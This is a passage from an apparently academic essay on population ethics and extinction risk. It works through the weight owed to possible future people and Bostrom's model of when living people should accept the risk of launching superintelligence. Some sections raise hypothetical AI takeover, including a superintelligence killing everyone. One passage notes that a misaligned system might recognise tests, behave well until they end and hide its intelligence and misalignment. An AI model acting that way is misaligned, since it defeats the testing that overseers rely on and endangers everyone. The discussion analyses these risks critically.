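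If extinction makes no difference to people alive now, giving possible people any weight above zero makes it worse than continuing, provided that later lives are good on balance. A larger weight is needed if extinction benefits people alive now. In Parfit's thousand-year case, people alive now gain 7,680 billion life-years by having no children. That is more than 100 billion later people would have had, so even full weight would not make the childless ending worse. With 100 trillion later people, a weight of 0.11 percent would be enough.

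Someone might instead count future misery fully and discount only future happiness, as McMahan's weaker asymmetry does. In the worked example, if later happiness has a weight above about 1 percent, it outweighs the later misery, so humanity's continuation is better than a childless ending. The weight must be above 5.6 percent for the later lives to matter more than the deaths of everyone now alive. So as long as miserable lives are rare, a small weight on happiness is enough to avoid concluding that extinction would be good. But if 10 percent of later people were miserable, happiness would need a weight of about 11 percent to balance their misery.

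### Why a small weight does not stay small

The 4.7 percent figure depends on having only 100 billion later people. With 100 trillion people and the same mix of lives, the break-even weight is about 1 in 21,000. With 10^16 people living 70 good years each, it is about 1 in 2.2 million, and Bostrom's estimates for simulated minds would make it far smaller.

Suppose someone gives possible people a weight of 1 percent. If she expects 100 billion of them, she will think the worst thing about an extinction catastrophe is the deaths of people now alive. If she expects 10^16, she will think the loss of future lives is more than 20,000 times as bad as those deaths. Her ethical view is the same in both cases, and the difference comes from her estimate of how long humanity might last. Her view is much closer to the total view than a weight of 1 percent suggests.

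Giving possible people a little weight also changes the cost-effectiveness estimate. Lewis's assumptions gave a cost of about $4,000 per life-year for preventing extinction, counting only living people. If the program also saved the chance of a future with 100 trillion people, and their years counted a thousandth as much as living people's, the cost would fall to about $140 per life-year.

One could keep possible people from dominating by capping their total weight. For example, all later lives together might never count for more than half as much as the lives of the present generation. But then each further person would matter less the more people there already were, and a trillion extra happy people might make almost no difference. Someone who wants every possible person to have the same fixed weight, and wants the living to matter most however many possible people there are, has to set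 that weight at zero.

In *Scholarship*, a summary of her own work, Roberts uses the name Variabilism for her view that losses from never existing have "no moral significance whatsoever". If such losses counted for even a millionth of an ordinary loss, those of 10^16 possible people would add up to more than twice the loss to everyone now alive. Her loss distinction thesis gives a reason for setting the weight at zero, but it is hard to think of a reason for setting it at 2 percent rather than 3.

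Chappell denies that partiality toward actual people can justify the Asymmetry, because partiality doesn't usually reduce anyone's weight to zero. Parents who put their own children first still think it matters whether other children live or die. Roberts can reply that she gives some losses no weight because of where they occur, not out of favoritism. But if the happiness people miss by never existing has no weight, the smallest benefit to a living person can outweigh a billion wonderful lives.

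### Being unsure which view is right

Few people are certain that the right weight is zero. Suppose someone thinks the total view is 5 percent likely to be true and the present-people view 95 percent likely. A year of good life for a living person has the same value on both views, while a year for a possible person has that value only on the total view and none on the present-people view. If she averages the values by how likely she thinks each view is, she gives a possible person's year 5 percent of the weight of a living person's, just as she would if she were certain that 5 percent was the right weight. That is already above the break-even weight in the worked example.

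Greaves and Ord (2017) develop this argument in general terms in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*. They consider the rule of maximizing expected moral value, which weights each option's value on each theory by one's credence in that theory. They show that under this rule, however low one's credence in the total view, it "overpowers" a range of rivals as the number of possible future people grows.

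In one example, seven billion living people can each give up 0.1 percent of their lifetime welfare to reduce the probability of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. Humanity is expected to last another million years, with seven billion new people each century, or 70 trillion in all. Living people would give up the equivalent of seven million whole lives, and the lower risk would save 700 million future lives in expectation. The sacrifice is therefore a net gain of 693 million lives on the total view, but a net loss of seven million on a person-affecting view.

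Suppose someone has 2 percent credence in the total view and 98 percent in the person-affecting view. Weighted by these credences, the sacrifice gains 2 percent of 693 million lives, or 13.86 million, and loses 98 percent of seven million, or 6.86 million. The net gain of seven million lives favors the sacrifice, even though she is almost sure that it does more harm than good. The gains and losses would be equal if her credence in the total view were 1 percent. In a similar example about settling 100,000 planets, Greaves and Ord find that a credence of about 1 in 100 million would be enough.

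They leave out theories on which some outcomes are incomparable or "better than" can be cyclic. That excludes greedy neutrality, the most developed defense of the claim that adding happy people makes nothing better. Their list of rivals also omits the simple additive version of the Asymmetry, which behaves differently from the others. In the worked example, the total view favors humanity's continuation over a childless ending by 6,860 billion life-years, and the additive Asymmetry opposes it by 70 billion. Both numbers grow in proportion to the future population, so however large the future is, the total view outweighs the additive Asymmetry only if one's credence in it is more than about 1 percent of one's credence in the additive Asymmetry.

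### Other ways to handle the uncertainty

The simplest alternative is to act on whichever theory one thinks most likely. Greaves and Ord object that someone with 10 percent credence in her favorite theory might then choose an option that she is 90 percent sure is much worse than another.

Weighing theories against each other also requires a common unit of value. The total view and the present-people view have one because they agree about the value of a year to a living person, but not all theories do. Greaves and Ord compare four people at welfare level 50 with 16 people at level 25. The larger group has 200 more units of total welfare, but its average is 25 lower. Nothing in the total view or the average view determines how many units of total welfare are worth one unit of average welfare, and multiplying all the averages by a million would reverse which group ranks higher when the two views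 are combined.

Some philosophers therefore normalize the stakes, rescaling the theories to give them equal influence. One method makes the difference between the best and worst options the same on every theory. If the only options are to make the sacrifice or refuse it, the 693 million and the seven million both become 1, and we should follow the total view only if our credence in it is above 50 percent. But if we add a third option that is terrible only on the person-affecting view, the sacrifice becomes less bad relative to that view's new range, so an option nobody would choose can change what we should do. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) devotes a chapter to variance voting, which equalizes the spread of each theory's values. Greaves and Ord say that the total view can still dominate on some of these methods, but less easily.

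Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. With 2 percent credence, the total view would have two of 100 seats and would lose a straight vote on the sacrifice. But its delegates care far more about extinction than about most other questions, so they might support the majority elsewhere in return for a modest program against extinction. This would give the total view some influence without letting it decide everything. It is less clear what bargain the delegates would reach, or why a real person should act on an imaginary bargain.

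Another objection is that maximizing expected moral value is fanatical, because it lets a tiny credence in an extreme theory settle every decision. Greaves and Ord agree that this is sometimes absurd. Nobody should burn cats because of a minute credence that doing so is extremely good. They also discuss Bostrom's story of an unarmed mugger who offers any finite reward you name in return for your wallet. However little you trust him, a large enough promised reward seems to make handing over the wallet worthwhile.

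But they think population ethics is more like buying house insurance, which is sensible even if the chance of a claim is well under 1 percent. The total view has serious defenders and all its rivals have serious problems, so they doubt that anyone should give it less than about 1 percent credence. This is a good reply about the moral probability, but the sacrifice in their example also has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction. For someone with 2 percent credence in the total view, the chance that the view is true and the sacrifice makes the difference is one in five million, much smaller than the risks people normally insure against. The objection has more force against a single small effort than against a large program that would noticeably reduce the risk.

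### What it costs to neglect the far future

In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson (2023) examines what else someone must reject if she rejects longtermism in principle, without doing these calculations. He assumes that we can benefit present people for certain, while any attempt to benefit people in the far future has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and changes who those people are. She must then deny that the attempt could ever be better than benefiting present people, however many later people there were and however much better their lives would be.

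Wilkinson begins with cases that involve no risk. In this simplified version of his argument, 1 stands for a great life and 0 for a life that is merely okay but still worth living.

| Outcome | Present person | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great present | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Great future | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Rearranged | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |

Great present is better than Great future for the present person and worse for nobody. But if it doesn't matter who has which life, Great future is exactly as good as Rearranged, because each contains two great lives and one okay life. Rearranged is better than Great present, because it has the same people and is better for Ann and worse for nobody. If "better than" is transitive, Great future must be better than Great present.

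Many people with person-affecting views will reply that it does matter who has which life. Wilkinson therefore gives another proof, which assumes only that any two outcomes with the same number of people are comparable. If benefits to the person who exists in both outcomes always took priority, he could construct three outcomes that form a circle, each at least as good as the next. All three would then be equally good, and improving one person's life in one of them leads to a contradiction. To avoid it, one must deny that equally large populations are always comparable, give up transitivity, or deny that it is always better to benefit someone when the same people exist and nobody loses.

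To bring in risk, Wilkinson slightly lowers the probability of the great future while making it much better, and repeats this until the probability is 1 in 1,000. If each step is an improvement, the final gamble is better than the certain benefit to present people. Anyone who accepts the result when there is no risk but rejects the gamble must either give up transitivity or accept what he calls Timidity, the view that at some point no gain, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in probability.

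Another proof uses the principle that our choices should not depend on events they cannot affect, such as how many people lived in ancient Egypt and how good their lives were. A limit on the total value of all lives, past and future, conflicts with this principle because the value another life can add then depends on how many people have already lived.

These results mostly concern futures with equal numbers of people. Wilkinson extends them to larger populations by adding the premise that if one outcome is better than another, it is still at least as good after we add an extremely well-off person to it. Supporters of greedy neutrality reject this because they think adding a happy person can cancel an improvement. They could accept that the outcome is no worse, but that would not show that the larger future is better.

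Wilkinson's cases also contain many later people whichever option we choose. They do not imply that living people should give anything up to prevent a future with nobody in it. His results therefore count most heavily against the present-people view, and less heavily against a theory like Thomas's, which ignores only the happiness of extra people.

### How continuing risk narrows the gap

Wilkinson thinks it would be better to accept longtermism than to give up these principles, but he allows that one may reject it on empirical grounds. Thorstad (2023) takes this approach in *High risk, low reward*. In his simplest model, each century of human life has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

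The table applies this formula to a world with ten billion people alive at any time, all with good lives. The last column gives the weight at which losing these later lives would count as much as the 320 billion life-years that people now alive would lose.

| Extinction risk per century | Expected later centuries | Later life-years | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 4 | 4,000 billion | 8 percent |
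| 1 percent | 99 | 99,000 billion | 0.32 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 999 | 999,000 billion | 0.032 percent |

At a constant risk of 20 percent, someone who gives possible people a weight of 5 percent can consistently think that the deaths of living people would be the worst part of extinction. Extinction is still more than 13 times as bad on the total view as on the present-people view, but the difference is no longer astronomical.

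High risk also limits what we can achieve by reducing it. If we cut this century's risk *r* by a fraction *f*, the chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, the value of this century and all the expected later ones. Multiplying the two gives *fv*, so halving the risk is worth half a century's value whether it starts at 20 percent or 2 percent. But halving a 20 percent risk prevents ten times as many expected deaths among people now alive as halving a 2 percent risk. Pessimism about extinction therefore strengthens the person-affecting case for prevention but not the total view's.

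The result changes if later centuries would be better or more populous than this one, and it changes most if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and then falls permanently to 0.01 percent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 160 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk never falls. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the value falls to about a tenth of a century again. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on safety, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does and might do better to enjoy her remaining time.

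Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly. Space settlement would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes this century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, much as they tend to spend more on cleaning up pollution. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety research can itself create dangers. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also direct one toward Earth.

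These are reasons to think a short dangerous period is unlikely, but an unlikely possibility can still account for most of the expected value. If there is a 1 percent chance that the risk will fall to 0.01 percent after two centuries, and otherwise it stays at 20 percent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1.7 centuries in expectation, 17 times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay at 20 percent. Thorstad also leaves aside the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single body able to manage the remaining risks.

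## Extinction by AI and the risk present people should accept

Nobody benefits from an asteroid impact, so someone who counts only people alive now has no reason to tolerate the risk of one, apart from the cost of preventing it. Advanced AI is different because it might kill everyone now alive but might also cure their ageing, and both possibilities matter enormously on the present-people view.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can, and superintelligence is AI that would be far better at it. A superintelligence is misaligned if its goals conflict with human interests, and it might kill everyone in pursuing those goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this would almost certainly happen, and call for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replied in 2026 that a ban would not make people safe, because about 170,000 people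 die every day anyway. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill her, but she will die before long without it, so she may reasonably accept a risk that would be absurd for a healthy person.

His calculations count only the interests of existing people, so they apply the present-people view. He left an analysis that includes future generations for later work.

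### The 97 percent limit

Suppose that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, their life expectancy after the launch is 1,400(1 − *x*). That is more than 40 years if

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent.

In the worked example, a successful launch would give living people 11,200 billion life-years instead of 320 billion, so even a 3 percent chance of success would give them more in expectation, at 336 billion.

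The general formula uses death rates. Let *m*₀ be the annual death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch. Here *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is better if (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁ is greater than *q*₀/*m*₀, which means that

*x* < 1 − *q*₀*m*₁/(*q*₁*m*₀).

| What success would bring | Highest risk worth taking |
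|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life | 97 percent |
| 1,400 years, each twice as good | 99 percent |
| 60 years | 33 percent |
| 60 years, each twice as good | 67 percent |
| 1,400 years for one person in ten, 40 for the rest | 77 percent |
| 1,400 years for one person in 100, 40 for the rest | 25 percent |

*The first four rows follow from Bostrom's formula, and the last two extend it to unequal access*

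The limit is therefore high only if superintelligence would greatly lengthen most people's lives. An extra 20 years would justify a one-in-three risk, still far more than most people would expect. Some readers of the paper doubted that everyone would get the treatment. This matters little if a tenth of people would get it, but a great deal if only one in 100 would.

Others pointed out that death may not be the worst result. If failure meant 1,400 years of misery for everyone, each year as bad as a good year is good, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 percent to 49 percent. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, so the acceptable probability of misalignment could be higher than the acceptable probability of extinction, perhaps even 100 percent.

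### How long to wait

The most obvious alternative to launching now or never launching is to wait until the technology is safer. Waiting has a drawback on the present-people view, because people who die in the meantime get none of the benefit.

Suppose that the risk has fallen to *p* and continues to fall at a rate *k* a year. Waiting one more year lowers it by about *kp*, which adds *kp*/*m*₁ years to life expectancy. People also get one more ordinary year before the launch. But a share *m*₀ of them die during that year, and each loses the (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years that a launch would have given them on average. The gain and the loss are equal when

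*kp*/*m*₁ + 1 = *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁.

Multiplying by *m*₁ and rearranging gives the risk at which people should stop waiting:

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*).

With *k* = 0.1, this is about 19 percent. A risk that starts at 50 percent takes about 9.5 years to fall that far. Launching immediately would give people a life expectancy of 700 years. Waiting 9.5 years would raise it to about 900, even though a fifth of them would die before the launch. Waiting 50 years would almost eliminate the risk, but life expectancy would be only about 430 years because most people would die before the launch.

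The appendix to Bostrom's paper gives the best waiting time as (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)], where *p*₀ is the starting risk and *r* is the same as *k* in the formula above. This is exactly the time the risk takes to fall to the stopping level. His own figure for the example is 9.4 years because he assumes the risk falls by 10 percent each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.105.

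| Starting risk | Falls 1 percent a year | Falls 10 percent a year | Falls 50 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.8 months |
| 20 percent | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50 percent | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80 percent | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 95 percent | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |

*Best waiting times for living people, from Bostrom, with one figure recalculated*

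The recalculated figure is the 31.4 years in the bottom row. The paper prints 14.3 years there, the same as in the row above, but the formula in its appendix gives a different answer.

In the model, the best wait is short if safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. It is also short if research is very fast, because little time is needed. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by only 1 percent a year, launching immediately is best.

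However, the model probably overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Its constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 percent of people die each year. The actual figure is about 0.8 percent, since 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year out of eight billion people. People do have about 40 years left on average, but most of their deaths come toward the end of that period, while a constant rate puts many of them at the beginning. At the actual death rate, people should wait until the risk falls from 50 percent to about 6.5 percent, which takes 20 years. That rate would rise as the people now alive grew older, so the best wait under the model's other assumptions is probably between 9.5 and 20 years.

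### Impatience, caution and a short pause

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. If they discount each later year by 3 percent, 1,400 expected years are equivalent to only about 33 years of undiscounted life, and 40 expected years to about 18. The highest risk they should accept to launch immediately, rather than never, falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. In Bostrom's timing model, the best wait in the main example rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

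A person could have a reason other than impatience to discount this way. If she cares about her later self in proportion to how much of her present psychology remains, and 1 percent of it disappears each year, the limit is about 69 percent. The extreme result therefore depends on assuming that living people should care as much about the 1,000th year of their lives as about next year.

Discounting has the opposite effect if life after the launch would be much better, because people then have a reason to want the improvement sooner. With a 3 percent discount rate and years that are twice as good after the launch, the wait in the main example is 6.7 years. Making those years even better shortens the wait only up to a point. At this discount rate, if the risk is above about 34 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, people should not launch immediately, however good life after a successful launch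 would be, because waiting makes them sufficiently more likely to reach it.

Bostrom also allows for extra years becoming less valuable as lives get longer. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once, even with a small bonus for playing. When he adds this to the discounting and better quality of life, the wait in the main example rises from 6.7 years to 8.4. After that wait, these more cautious people would still accept an almost 21 percent risk of extinction.

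So far we have assumed that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks progress will be fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can examine the actual system and use it to help with their work. In one case he considers, AGI is five years away and the risk, now 50 percent, falls by 5 percent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for about four months, then by 25 percent over the next year, and more slowly after that. The best policy in this case is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives, which lowers the risk to about 20 percent.

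If people could also bring AGI forward, they should do so immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years, and launch with an extinction risk of about 26 percent. They would accept six more percentage points of risk to get the benefits five years earlier. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Testing during the pause could also change the decision. In one version of the model, the starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, with an average of 50 percent. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. Ignoring safety progress between tests, one pass would reduce the estimated risk to about 20 percent, and one failure would raise it to about 80 percent. People should therefore launch earlier after good results and later after bad ones. But this assumes that dangerous systems cannot recognize a test and behave well until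 it is over. Haggstrom warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence might hide both its intelligence and its misalignment.

### The delay a total view would accept

On the total view, ordinary deaths during the wait are also a loss, but a tiny one compared with the loss of all future generations. The main drawback of delay is that something else might end humanity first. An earlier model that Bostrom cites compares this danger with the risk of launching too soon. Suppose that the annual probability of extinction from other causes is *h*, that the risk from AI falls at a proportional rate of *k* per year, and that success would make humanity safe. The best time to launch is then when the risk from AI has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *k*).

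The table assumes that the risk starts at 50 percent and *k* is 0.1.

| What makes waiting costly | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Living people die at 2.5 percent a year | 19 percent | 9.5 years |
| Other causes of extinction, 0.1 percent a year | 1 percent | 39 years |
| Other causes of extinction, 0.01 percent a year | 0.1 percent | 62 years |
| Only the loss of time from a billion-year future | 1 in 100 million | 177 years |

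The first row gives the answer for living people, and the others give it for the total view. Bostrom's 2003 argument implied that reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The delay in the last row is much shorter because, at this rate of progress, hardly any risk remains after two centuries. Someone who holds the total view would be willing to wait millions of years, but would have no reason to wait that long when so little risk is left to remove.

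The two views may therefore disagree less about timing than about how bad extinction is. In this model, a 39-year wait would still give living people a life expectancy of about 545 years, far more than the 40 they would have if nobody ever launched superintelligence. A permanent ban would be worse on both views, as long as safety kept improving. The views disagree much more about how much risk to accept on the day of the launch. The total view also counts a permanent loss of humanity's potential that leaves living people unharmed, so its holders need to worry about misalignment even if it would kill nobody.

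### Killing 97 percent of people

In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk in his formula to stand for the expected share of people who die. One critic noticed that, on the simple model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is as good as the certain death of 97 percent of people, chosen at random, if survivors live for another 1,400 years in both cases. In the worked example, each option gives living people 336 billion life-years in expectation, which makes both slightly better than doing nothing. But killing 7.76 billion people so that 240 million others can live for centuries seems monstrous.

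The critic added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse than the killing, because the gamble will probably leave nobody to have descendants. This is a version of Parfit's comparison between 99 and 100 percent of people dying. On the total view, the 240 million survivors would make an enormous difference. On the present-people view, it makes no difference whether the deaths are concentrated in one possible outcome or spread across all of them.

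Bostrom replied that he had shown only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97 percent, and had not called such risks acceptable. He added that there might be reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. Some people also object to unequal outcomes, not only to unequal chances. These are good reasons to reject the killing, but they do not make the gamble any better. The more cautious models have the same problem, since launching with a 20 percent risk is equivalent in life-years to killing one person in five.

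Another critic argued that if each earlier generation had used the same reasoning and gambled humanity's survival on a small chance of immortality, humanity would probably have died out long ago. If ten generations had each taken a 20 percent risk of extinction, the chance of surviving all ten gambles would have been about 11 percent. A defender can say that earlier generations had no realistic way to cure ageing, so the expected benefits would not have justified the gamble. But if they had had one, the present-people view would have required them to ignore everyone born since. This is a powerful objection to the view, whatever the correct figures for AI are.

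### What living people want

Besides long and pleasant lives, people want their children to flourish, and many want humanity to survive after they die. A theory that counts only living people can still count these preferences.

Bostrom finds that concern for relatives roughly cancels out. An old woman may want a slower launch for the sake of her grandchildren, but they may want a faster one for her sake. Critics reply that people also want the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. He agrees that such preferences exist, but thinks that AI might help people understand the world, and that the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimize existential risk.

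That separation is hard to justify if satisfying people's preferences is part of what benefits them. A living person who wants humanity to survive has a stake in its survival, just as a parent has a stake in her child's future after she dies. Even a modest preference could justify a much longer wait. Suppose living people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy, or 90 years out of 900, for humanity's sake. In the example with a 50 percent starting risk and *k* = 0.1, they could then wait about 20 years instead of 9.5, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to about 7 percent.

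It is uncertain whether people would give up that much. Critics pointed to plans for storing nuclear waste safely for centuries as evidence that people care about their descendants. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on people alive now and leave large debts to later generations. But neither kind of spending directly measures concern about extinction, because someone may care little about how rich people will be in 200 years and still care very much that people exist then.

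Haggstrom doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in these models. He expects that if they were asked what chance of being killed by AI they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. He imagines a defender of the models replying that people are confused about what they really want, but he calls this a kind of paternalism and rejects it when longer lives come with a 95 percent chance that everyone dies. He would require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

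Bostrom's surgery comparison is weakest on consent, because a heart patient can refuse an operation but nobody could refuse to take part in the launch of superintelligence. He has said that analyzing the patient's options can help her decide without taking the decision away from her. That is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but it does not show who may act on it. Under Finneron-Burns's contractualist position, a gain in average life expectancy would also not be enough to justify the launch, since each person could object to being killed because others were willing to gamble for the benefits.

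Haggstrom also suspects that the paper's restriction to living people lets Bostrom disown its conclusion too easily. Readers may take the conclusion as support for racing ahead, while Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one perspective implies. In response to similar complaints, Bostrom called that perspective one possible part of a more plausible theory, perhaps with its own delegates in a moral parliament, and did not endorse it as the whole truth. He also says in the paper that its results do not support any particular policy.

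### Young people, old people and other cures

The average wait covers people whose interests conflict. With *k* = 0.1, someone with a constant death rate of one in ten a year, and so ten years left on average, should want to launch at a risk of just under 50 percent. Someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk is about 14 percent, which takes 13 years if it starts at 50 percent. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that these calculations assume for everyone after a successful launch. If life would be no better afterwards, she loses nothing by waiting another year, and should prefer to wait as long as the risk is falling and she stays healthy.

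Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the wait. Old, sick and poor people tend to have less to lose from failure and more to gain from success, and some of them would not survive a long wait. He rejects the objection that the young have a stronger claim to caution because someone who has reached 70 has already had a full life. He thinks this confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. If a treatment restored people's health and kept their friends alive, he sees no reason why their next decade should be worth less because they had already lived seven.

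Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. If there were a 25 percent chance that everyone would live for 1,400 years anyway, and they would otherwise have 40 years left, their life expectancy without superintelligence would be 380 years. The highest acceptable risk would then fall from 97 percent to 73 percent. A 50 percent chance would lower it to 49 percent. Even a cure still several years away would be a strong reason to wait. In Bostrom's example, people know that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. They could wait 50 years for safer AI at about the same risk of death as people now face in less than ten years.

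A critic complained that the paper describes how such a cure would change the results but doesn't estimate how likely it is. The omission matters because people could make a cure more likely by spending more on ageing research. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine or cryonics would justify waiting longer, but noted that progress against ageing has been slow and hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He also suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed up medical research, which would be another reason to delay a pause until late in AI development.

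A badly planned pause could also increase the danger. Bostrom mentions that work could move to secret military projects, or that hardware could keep improving during the pause, leading to a sudden and less controllable leap in AI when it ended. A temporary halt might also become permanent. He is more optimistic about a leading developer using its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But it might last only a few months, in which case the 1.3-year pause in his example would require some agreement between competitors.

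### Income and spending on safety

AI might make people richer without making them live longer. The economist Charles Jones modeled this possibility in 2024. In Bostrom's summary of the model, a utilitarian planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant annual risk of causing extinction. The planner's choice depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

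A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that AI raises everyone's income by about 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. People can stop using it at any time and keep the income they have reached. Suppose also that a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units, and that a 1 percent rise in that income adds 0.01 units to the year's value.

If every doubling of income adds the same amount of value, people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a 33 percent risk of extinction in return for about a 55-fold increase in income. If extra income instead loses its value faster, so that no income could make a year worth more than 7, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 percent.

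Longer life differs from higher income because it adds years instead of making existing ones more luxurious. If AI doubled remaining life from 40 to 80 years, people who valued every year equally would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. Jones likewise found that the total risk worth taking is much greater if AI also reduces mortality. So the present-people view can support a dangerous launch even if rich people have little use for more money.

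The value of staying alive also supports spending heavily on safety. Hall and Jones, whom Bostrom cites, argued that as people get richer, extra consumption becomes less valuable to them while extra years of life remain valuable, so they spend more of their income on health. At $7 million per life, the value Shulman and Thornley use, reducing the risk of death by one percentage point is worth $70,000 to each American, or about $23 trillion for 330 million people, without counting any value for later generations.

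Faster progress on safety would also improve the outcome for living people. In the example with a 50 percent starting risk, doubling *k* from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the best wait from 9.5 to 7.7 years, lowers the risk at launch from 19 to 11 percent, and adds about 140 years to the average person's life expectancy. Someone who counts only living people therefore has strong reason to fund safety research whether or not she wants AI development to slow down.

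### How the three families judge a hostile superintelligence

Torres asks what equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist views imply about extinction by a misaligned superintelligence. Torres doubts that such an event is likely, but uses it to separate the reasons for calling it bad. In the main case, a superintelligence kills everyone on Earth within a week by means no human can understand, then uses their atoms for its own purposes.

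On an equivalence view, this would be the worst possible catastrophe because it would have the most victims. Its badness would consist entirely of their suffering and early deaths. If the superintelligence killed everyone instantly and without warning, whether this was bad would depend on whether a painless death harms the person who dies. In another of Torres's cases, the superintelligence uses honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and humanity dies out after 120 years. Someone with an equivalence view would not object to this extinction if people chose it freely and did not suffer as a result.

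Supporters of further-loss views would regard even that peaceful ending as a tragedy, because of the good lives that would never be lived, the end of science and art, or the loss of the only beings known to act for moral reasons. A violent takeover would add billions of early deaths, but many of these supporters would consider those deaths a small part of the total loss.

Most pro-extinctionists would welcome the peaceful ending and condemn the violent takeover, though they would think the situation afterward better than if humanity had continued. Torres names one fringe environmental group that advocates exterminating humanity by force.

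Even the violent takeover might not count as human extinction if humanity is defined broadly. Bostrom has defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include the superintelligence itself. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with at least our moral status.

### Whether AI successors would make up for the loss

*The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* contrasts extinction by AI with an asteroid impact. The asteroid would kill everyone alive and prevent any later civilization. A superintelligence that killed everyone might build a civilization of its own. If the minds in it were conscious and had good lives, then on the total view their welfare would matter as much as human welfare.

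In the worked example, AI successors whose lives were worth a total of 7,180 billion good human life-years would fully make up for the loss from a sudden catastrophe. That total is small by the standards of this literature. If there were one million successors for each person now alive, each successor's life would need to be worth less than one thousandth of a good human life-year.

This could eliminate the total view's case for extra caution. If the successors' civilization has a fraction *a* of the value of a future in which humanity survives, a takeover loses only 1 − *a* of that value. With *k* = 0.1 and a 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction from other causes that would leave no successors, the acceptable risk of takeover is about 1 percent divided by 1 − *a*.

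| Value of the successors' civilization | Acceptable risk of takeover | Wait from a 50 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 percent | 39 years |
| Half as good | 2 percent | 32 years |
| 90 percent as good | 10 percent | 16 years |
| 95 percent as good | 20 percent | 9 years |

In the last row, someone who holds the total view should launch at about the same time as someone who counts only living people. If the successors' future would be better than ours, she should prefer a takeover, setting aside the harm to people alive now. She might still object morally to killing them, but the value of the long-term future would no longer be a reason against a takeover.

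But successors might not have good lives. An AI that wiped out humanity might not be conscious, might create vast numbers of suffering minds, or might fill the universe with machinery that contained no welfare. On the total view, the expected value of *a* therefore matters more than whether intelligence survives, and that value could be negative. The AI's future must also be compared with the future that humanity would otherwise have. A civilization of happy AI systems might be far better than an empty planet and still much worse than a future in which humans and AI systems flourished together.

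On the present-people view, the happiness of successors created after the takeover would not offset any of the loss, however many successors there were, because they do not exist when people make the choice. Eight billion people would still lose 320 billion life-years, or as many as 11,200 billion if they could otherwise have lived for 1,400 years. The only exception would be successors who were continuations of living people, for example if the AI scanned people's brains and the resulting simulations preserved what matters in survival.

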